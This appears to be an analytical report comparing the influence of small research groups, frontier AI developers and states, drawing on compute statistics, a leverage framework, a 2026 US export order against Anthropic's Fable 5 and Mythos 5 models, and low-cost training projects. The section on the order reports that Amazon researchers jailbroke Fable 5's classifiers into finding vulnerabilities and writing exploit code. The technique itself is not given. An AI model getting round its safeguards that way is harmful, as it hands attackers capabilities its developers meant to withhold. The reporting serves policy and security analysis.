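# What a small group can influence in the race to build advanced AI, compared with frontier developers and states

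## The actors, their resources and what leverage means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. A few companies are trying to build it. Several governments are trying to steer that work or speed it up, and a much larger number of academics, nonprofit staff and independent researchers hope to influence it.

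The frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the few other companies that train the most capable general models. They decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. States mostly do not train leading models themselves, but they can pass laws, control exports, spend public money and give orders to companies on their territory. A small group here means a university group, a nonprofit or an informal team, of one person to a few dozen, without the computing power to train a frontier model. It cannot give orders to anyone and lacks the money companies spend on lobbying, so it has to work through other people. It can publish a method they may use or a finding they may act on, or send its own members to work for them.

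### How to measure computing power

Compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, separates these actors more sharply than any other resource. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP and the speed of a chip by the FLOP it can do per second.

Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. The usual standard for comparing them is one Nvidia model, the H100. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 teraFLOP per second, or nearly two thousand trillion operations, in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI. At that speed, a single H100 would do about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in a day. Epoch AI converts fleets of mixed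 chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for instance, does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The unit is convenient but a little misleading. It is based on chips' theoretical speed, and real workloads run slower. It also ignores how the chips are connected. A thousand GPUs on one fast network can train a model that the same GPUs could not train if they were scattered over fifty campuses.

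AI developers use compute for training, inference and experiments, and the differences between these uses affect what a small group can do. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by passing huge amounts of data through it, which takes months for the largest models. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. It takes far less compute per answer, but it continues for as long as the model is in use, and the total grows with the number of users. Experiments are the many smaller runs in which researchers test ideas before committing to a large one. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, according to a note in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A university group can also run experiments, though fewer and smaller ones.

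### The gap between a frontier developer and a university

Epoch AI has estimated the compute that five large American developers were using at the end of 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
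| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is among the firmer ones because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this capacity into H100-equivalents, using the power draw of each Nvidia model and the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time. By this method, OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then to 1.7 million, about seventeenfold in two years. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025, gave a similar figure of 1.64 million.

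These numbers are a year old. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected another year of roughly fourfold growth in the two companies' computing power.

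Universities have far less computing power. Harvard's Kempner Institute runs one of the largest academic clusters in the United States, with 1,144 Nvidia GPUs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). OpenAI's estimated 1,743,000 H100-equivalents are about 1,500 times that number, but Harvard's chips are not all H100s. The cluster has 384 H100s and 424 H200s, which have more memory but count as one H100-equivalent each. If the remaining 336 GPUs are older and slower, the cluster is worth between 808 and 1,144 H100-equivalents, and the ratio is between 1,500 and 2,200 to one. Even this comparison favors Harvard, because its count includes an expansion that more than doubled the cluster and was announced in March 2026, after the date of the OpenAI estimate.

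Kempner's standard rules limit each user to 16 of the cluster's GPUs at once, and most academics elsewhere have access to fewer. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 and found that the typical one could use four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. The sample was small, consisted mostly of doctoral students and was recruited by word of mouth and on social media, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Hardware has also improved since then, but the order of magnitude is probably still right for a group without a wealthy host institution.

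If the four GPUs are A100s, the data-centre chip that preceded the H100, each does somewhat under a third of an H100's work according to its specifications. Timings by Khandelwal and colleagues put the figure at a little under half, since four A100s took 18 days to train a language model with a billion parameters and four H100s took eight. Either way, the four chips equal between one and two H100s, and OpenAI's fleet is about a million times larger.

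That comparison is not quite fair because it sets a company against a person. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served its users, and many researchers shared the rest. If 2,000 people (a number invented for scale) had shared that remaining half equally, each would have had about 435 H100-equivalents, some hundreds of times what the academic had. That gap is the relevant one for someone choosing where to work, but the million-fold gap is still the relevant one for who can train a frontier model, because a company can put a large part of its fleet on one job.

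Four GPUs are still enough for real research. The billion-parameter model in the timings above originally took 64 GPUs three days, and Khandelwal and colleagues cut the total GPU time by more than half with better settings and newer software. But a model of 6.9 billion parameters would have taken the same four A100s 170 days, longer than most academics can keep them.

Universities also have far less money than frontier developers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that an American computing department at the 90th percentile spends $45.5 million a year on all research. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about 1,100 times that. Harvard is considering a $25 million purchase of GPUs that would roughly double its AI computing capacity. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends that much in about six hours. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a main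 source of grants for this research, made about 20% fewer new awards in its 2025 financial year and funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%. Companies also pay AI researchers far more than universities do.

The gap in computing capacity between universities and industry is widening. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, put yearly growth at about 18% for university clusters, 43% for national laboratories and 78% for industry. At those rates, a university doubles its capacity in about four years and industry in a little over one.

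Until 2014, academia produced more notable machine-learning models each year than industry did, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). For 2025, HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable models from industry, 91.6% of the total, against one from academia and five from collaborations between the two. The count comes from a list that Epoch AI curates by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or had historical importance. It is a fair guide to who trains important models but a much weaker guide to where the ideas in them came from, since a Google model that uses a method invented by a student still counts as a Google model.

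Citations give a less lopsided view of the same question. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that institutions with more computing power tend to produce more cited work, but that the number of GPUs has only a modest correlation with citations and access to compute does not guarantee impact. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for papers at leading language processing conferences. Both papers report correlations, and a citation is weak evidence that a frontier developer changed course. Still, the findings make it hard to argue that a group's influence simply scales with its hardware.

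The developers also depend on a few suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A state that can influence these suppliers can influence the developers, however little computing power it has itself.

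### What public compute programmes add

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by lending researchers time on shared machines. The American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated the pilot's initial capacity at about 5,000 H100s. OpenAI was using about 350 times as many at the end of 2025. The NAIRR Pilot's list of federally supported machines includes one in Texas with 608 H100-class chips and one in Illinois with 456.

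The program served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). If they had all shared the initial capacity equally and at the same time, each would have had between five and six H100s. In practice, they did not all use it at once, and some got much more than others. On the older national systems that NSF supports, researchers at the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time between 2014 and 2023, according to Allen and Taufer.

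NSF counts more than 25 private partners that have contributed to the pilot. One of them, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised a million H100-hours, which NSF said would support research from engineering to climate. That is a large gift for a university, equal to 114 H100s running for a year, but OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply it in about 35 minutes. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The award pays for coordination, a common portal and user support, but does not by itself buy a large new stock of chips.

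Britain has concentrated on fewer and bigger machines. The first stage of its AI Research Resource cost £250 million and centred on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Isambard-AI has about 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page, and Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects on the two machines. The consultancy London Economics evaluated the early stages for the government and judged them a success. About two-fifths of the users who answered its survey said that access had led to new products, services or other innovations, though receiving free computing time gave them some reason to answer favourably. The evaluation also found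 early signs that limited capacity was starting to hold back demand.

An ordinary project gets a modest share of the computing time. One standard route, described in a funding call that Startup Networks reposted, offered up to 10,000 GPU-hours for use within three months. That would keep four to five GPUs running continuously, about as many as the typical academic already had in the 2024 survey, although the chips are better.

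The British government plans to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030, and has set aside up to £2 billion for public compute. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 109,000 chips. If those were all H100s, Britain's public researchers would have roughly as much compute in 2030 as OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Newer chips will be more powerful, but the developers will be buying them too. Public compute can let a small group test an idea properly, perhaps at a large enough scale for a developer to take the result seriously. It does not let the group compete in training frontier models, and the current plans would not change that.

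### Leverage and counterfactual effect

A group with a millionth of a company's compute need not have a millionth of its influence. To say how much influence it has, two definitions help. The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Leverage is that effect relative to the resources the actor spent:

leverage = (outcome with the action − outcome without it) ÷ resources spent

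An actor can have high leverage and still have only a small effect. If a state spends billions to change something a lot, and a student spends almost nothing to change it slightly, the student has more leverage even though the state has more influence.

In an invented example, three researchers spend $50,000 and find a way to train the same model with 10% less compute. If nobody else uses the method, they save a tenth of the training time on their own four GPUs. If a developer that spends $10 billion a year on training adopts it, that developer saves $1 billion a year. Almost all of the method's effect depends on someone else deciding to use it.

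Suppose the developer's own staff would have found the method six months later. The three researchers can then claim only half a year of the $1 billion annual saving, or $500 million. If the staff would have found it only a week later, the figure drops to about $19 million. That is still nearly 400 times what the researchers spent, so even a short lead can be worth a lot when the adopter is large.

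The expected return is lower before the work begins, because nobody knows whether the method will work or whether a developer will adopt it. If the chance of both is one in a thousand, the expected saving with the six-month lead is $500,000, or ten times the cost. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the project would be expected to lose money. The famous cases of small-group influence are famous because someone adopted the idea, so leverage calculated from them is much higher than a new group should expect.

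The time until someone else would have done the same thing is the hardest quantity to estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the action. If two other teams published the same result within weeks, the counterfactual effect of the first was probably short-lived. If an idea was public for years before anyone tried it at scale, the person who finally did may have mattered more. An adopter's account of where it got the idea is also useful, though companies don't always give credit or disclose their methods. This indirect evidence can support an estimate such as "months rather than years", but rarely a specific number.

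Counterfactual effects are not shares of a fixed total, so adding them up can count the same benefit twice. Without the three researchers, the developer would have gone without the saving for six months, and without the developer there would have been almost no saving. Each was necessary, so each has a counterfactual effect of $500 million. These effects add up to $1 billion, but the researchers and the developer together saved only $500 million.

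### Why timing and safety need separate accounts

The $500 million saving in the example matters here only for its effect on AGI, which depends on how the developer spends the money. The three researchers do not control that decision. If the developer put the money into a larger training run, it would probably bring AGI a little closer. If it spent the money on testing its models for dangerous behaviour, it could make AGI safer without changing when it arrives.

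Safety work can also affect how soon advanced AI is built. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model a better product, and the revenue pays for more chips. Whether the technique helps on balance depends on the size of each effect.

Whether a delay improves safety depends on which developers it slows and what happens in the meantime. A delay that applies to every developer gives researchers more time to learn how to control advanced systems, if they use it, but one that slows only the most careful developer may give a less careful one the lead. If companies keep buying chips while work on better methods is paused, progress could be more abrupt when it resumes. People can therefore agree on how many months an action added or removed and still disagree about whether it did any good.

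One of the two effects is a length of time, and the other is a change in the chance or severity of harm, so adding them together requires a view on how much a month of extra preparation is worth. That view usually depends on how dangerous one thinks AGI is.

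## What a state can do: the US order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By about ten that evening, no customer anywhere could use either of them. According to a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. No small group has a comparable power, and what the order achieved in the following weeks gives some idea of how far a state's power goes.

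### From release to restoration

Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software, which makes them useful both to people who repair it and to people who attack it. When Anthropic introduced the first one in April, it gave access only to selected companies, through a programme called Glasswing, so that they could fix their own systems before attackers caught up. Officials grew more uneasy as the programme expanded. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House then threatened export controls for the first time, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic cut off the telecoms company's access, though a source close to Anthropic said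 it had not needed a threat to do so.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around these safeguards, called a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

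Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent the same day.

On Friday, officials spent hours pressing Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take them down, an Anthropic source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same things. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

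Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the first talks ended on Tuesday 16 June without agreement. The company then trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to US organisations that the government had approved.

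### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, but did not ban them outright. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, his department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. A new regulation normally goes through public notice and comment, but BIS can avoid this by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, and Lutnick warned Anthropic of criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

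The regulations also apply to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, or a "deemed export". Foreign nationals include everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and some of Anthropic's engineers were in this group.

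Anthropic had no way to tell these people apart from its other users. A customer opening an account provides an email address and connects from an IP address, which shows roughly where a computer is but can be disguised with cheap software. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that neither address shows citizenship. The company could perhaps have checked passports if it had had months to prepare, but it had only hours, so the only sure way to exclude foreigners was to block all users.

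Lutnick seems to have intended this result. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei read the letter, realised that the models would have to come down, and called Lutnick back. Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

It is doubtful that the law allowed the order. Customers never receive the model. Its weights (parameters) stay on Anthropic's servers, and only questions and answers cross the border. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The government could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with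 difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code.

Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the government's authority more plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled information. But he too thought it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

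Anthropic complied on the first night, as most companies would. It faced penalties if it misjudged the law, and it was preparing to go public, which is harder during a fight with the government. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Although the order's legal basis was doubtful, it worked about as well for those 18 days as it would have with a clear one.

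### Whose advice counted

Jassy's call is the best-documented influence on the decision, but it was not the only one. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though it is unclear how the White House knew of this. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", but he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns (S&P Global, 2026).

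If Jassy had said nothing, the administration might well have restricted Fable 5 or its successor anyway, given the NSA's campaign and the earlier threat, but probably not three days after the release. His call took almost no effort and may have brought the order forward by weeks, which is very high leverage by the definition above. But he did not control the result. He had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, and the government acted against only one company, in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion.

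Government specialists played a smaller part in imposing the order than in lifting it. When a member of Congress asked who had analysed the risk, Kessler named the Commerce Department's own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI was "only peripherally involved". Its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing, and his staff seem to have tested the model some days before it went offline, but the decision resulted from a contest among people with access to the president. Other departments did not formally review it either. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from State, Defense and Energy.

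The specialists had more influence once talks began. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and that the company had to make more. Agency heads approved the release only after those further changes.

Outside experts had less effect. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), but the controls stayed until Anthropic had changed its safeguards. Officials regarded one expert Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat", so political reputation probably affected whose technical opinion they believed. A university group that had found the same jailbreak could have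 published it or sent it to Anthropic or CAISI, but would have been very unlikely to discuss it with the Treasury Secretary the same day.

### Reasons and objections

The administration's case began with Anthropic's own warnings that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public without protection. The argument for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on its safeguards. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the president, said that a trusted partner had found a way to bypass them and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials called the controls a last resort. They did not restrict other companies' models because, in their view, none had reached the level of Mythos.

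Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had not unlocked the abilities that make Mythos unusual. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but Moussouris and the signatories of the open letter reached similar conclusions. The officials could answer that a method that exposes a minor ability might later expose a worse one, and that they had no time to find out. By that reasoning, though, any jailbreak would justify a shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) pointed out that no company can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every company would halt new releases.

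Other critics objected to the choice of tool. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), called the order "not well thought-out" because it shut out allies as well as adversaries. The order also took the models away from Americans who were using them to find and fix flaws.

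The most serious objection to the order was that it might reflect favouritism. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. A White House official said the two disputes were unrelated. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or an extreme form of concern for national security. It is hard for outsiders to settle the question because the government issued the order in a secret letter to one company, without stating its evidence or holding a hearing.

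Neither side disputed that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Amodei had called for such a power in an essay that month, provided it came with outside testing and protection against arbitrary use. Based on the public evidence, this jailbreak was a weak reason to use that power.

### The effect on research and on the timing of AGI

The order restricted the use of two models. Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other systems, and rival developers were unaffected. The order did not require Anthropic to stop training new models, and the company kept its chips, data and methods.

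Its research did suffer in one way. Foreign staff lost the use of the new models on 12 June, and Lutnick exempted them only on 26 June, for Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes. Goodrich complained that the order banned Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research and development. That is too strong, since they could go on working with older models, but people who write code with the newest model presumably work more slowly without it. Suppose that 40% of the research staff were foreign nationals and that each worked a quarter more slowly for the 14 days (both numbers are invented). The company would have lost

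0.40 × 0.25 × 14 = 1.4 days of research.

Even if the talks in Washington and the work on a new classifier tripled this loss, it would be under a week, at one of several developers. The order therefore directly delayed AGI by at most a few days, and perhaps not at all if another company gets there first.

The order's indirect effects could be larger, and it is unclear whether they would slow the race or speed it up. In late June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary government reviews of up to 30 days before release. A month's wait postpones revenue, but the developer can meanwhile use the finished model to help build the next one. Lasting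 limits on foreign staff would slow American developers more, because they recruit much of their talent abroad. But several European politicians responded to the shutdown by calling for AI that no foreign government can switch off. If those calls lead to well-funded new developers, the order could speed up the race.

The immediate safety gain was small. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment gives little support to the original decision.

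The government gained more from Anthropic's promises. The company promised to show officials its most capable models before release, report malicious activity and work with them on release standards. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments, but did not say how he would judge that. The executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models. But according to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers now understand that BIS can restrict their models if they stay outside the voluntary process. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight is likely to treat a voluntary review as compulsory. Whether this makes AGI safer depends on how well the reviewers can recognise a dangerous model.

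### European law and chip controls

The European Union has written its powers over AI developers into law in advance. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, a broad category that includes Claude. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, have the developer withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the company can challenge a fine in court. This process is slower than Lutnick's letter and harder to misuse. The Commission can keep a model out of a market of about 450 million people, but it cannot stop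 an American company from training its next model in the United States or selling it there.

American chip controls act earlier, on the compute that training requires. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Just Security explains that the department has regularly used "is informed" letters to do this, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that it sent some to Nvidia as recently as 2025. Chips are physical goods from a handful of manufacturers, and no developer can do a very large training run without them, so controls that last for years could slow Chinese developers far more than an 18-day order slowed Anthropic. The controls do not slow American developers, and they give Chinese developers a reason to make their own chips and do more with fewer. Enforcement also needs inspectors,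 and BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, still less than Anthropic was spending on compute every three days in the third quarter of 2026.

### What governments need from developers

The US government shut down Fable 5, but it had learned of the jailbreak from one company and needed another to fix it. Its regular testing also depends on developers. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to unreleased models, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. The agreements are voluntary, so CAISI, like an outside evaluator, can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it.

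Expertise was scarce in the White House too. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in the week after the order that Sriram Krishnan, who had a leading role in writing the administration's AI policy, was about to leave, as was the national cyber director's head of policy. Anthropic has since promised to lend staff to work alongside the government's evaluators and to provide a significant amount of compute for testing. This should improve the tests, but the evaluators will rely on help from a company whose products they are judging.

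Governments use these systems as well. Federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back, only months after the administration had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's models. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. The British government had no part in the decision and no equivalent model to offer them. Even the US government could not comfortably leave the order in place for long because, as Rozenshtein observed, a lengthy ban might have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

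Officials also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's own tests, the jailbreak that led to the order would score low on added ability. If governments adopt the scale, Anthropic and its partners will have influenced when the next order comes. Writing such a scale takes knowledge of computer security and almost no compute, so a university group could also do it, but it would have to persuade officials to use it.

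## Training models with little compute: DeepSeek-R1, s1, Olmo 3 and Apertus

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1's last stage of training at $294,000. By the end of that month, ten researchers, most of them at American universities, had trained a smaller model called s1 in 26 minutes. Both figures are accurate, but they cover only the final part of the work, so they don't by themselves show that a small group could build strong models itself instead of persuading a developer to adopt its ideas.

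### What the four projects spent

Developers build a language model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which post-training then teaches to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. Pretraining usually costs far more, so a model's reported cost depends heavily on whether it includes pretraining.

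The $294,000 paid only for post-training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3, a base model the company already had, and improved it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model attempted each question 16 times, and for mathematics a program checked the final answers. Each attempt then got a score relative to the others:

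score of attempt = (its reward − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely, without anyone having to write worked solutions. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths contest for American school students, the first version trained this way improved from 15.6% to 77.9%.

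This stage took 147,000 GPU-hours on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Training DeepSeek-V3 had taken 2.79 million GPU-hours, or $5.58 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Those figures exclude all earlier research and trial runs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours from the model's size and data, using standard formulas. This supports DeepSeek's low figure and shows that its training, though efficient, followed the usual relationship between compute and results.

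Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did even less of the work themselves in *s1*. They took a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it further on 16 H100s, the number of GPUs Harvard normally allows one user. The run used about seven GPU-hours, which would cost $14 at the price DeepSeek assumed.

Olmo 3 and Apertus differ because their makers also did the pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, built Olmo 3 with university partners and published its data, code and intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that the 32-billion-parameter version took 56 days to train on 1,024 H100s, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to pretraining and nine to post-training, including time lost to crashes.

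Apertus comes from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that the main training run for this version took about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures and downtime, on up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200s, chips in the same class as the H100. With these included, repeating the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or nearly 9 million GPU-hours. More than 100 scientists took part, and the electricity alone cost over a million Swiss francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*.

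| Work covered by the figure | People credited | Chips | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, main training | – | 2,048 H800s | 2.79 million | $5.58 million | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, added reasoning training | nearly 200 | 512 H800s | 147,000 | $294,000 | 79.8% |
| s1, added training | 10 | 16 H100s | 7 | $14 | 56.7% |
| Olmo 3 32B, both phases | 67 | up to 1,024 H100s | 1.38 million | $2.75 million | 80.6% |
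| Apertus 70B, pretraining | over 100 | up to 4,096 GH200s | 6 million | $12 million | 0.3% |

The Olmo score is for an updated version, Olmo 3.1, which needed another 21 days on 224 GPUs, at a cost of about $226,000. The teams did not all test their models in the same way, so small differences between the scores mean little.

The table leaves out the experiments that made the final runs possible. Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, without meaningful improvement. They also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and using a search method like the one that had worked for the game of Go, but gave up on both. Ai2 developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large one. A group that copies a published recipe can avoid much of the expense of such experiments.

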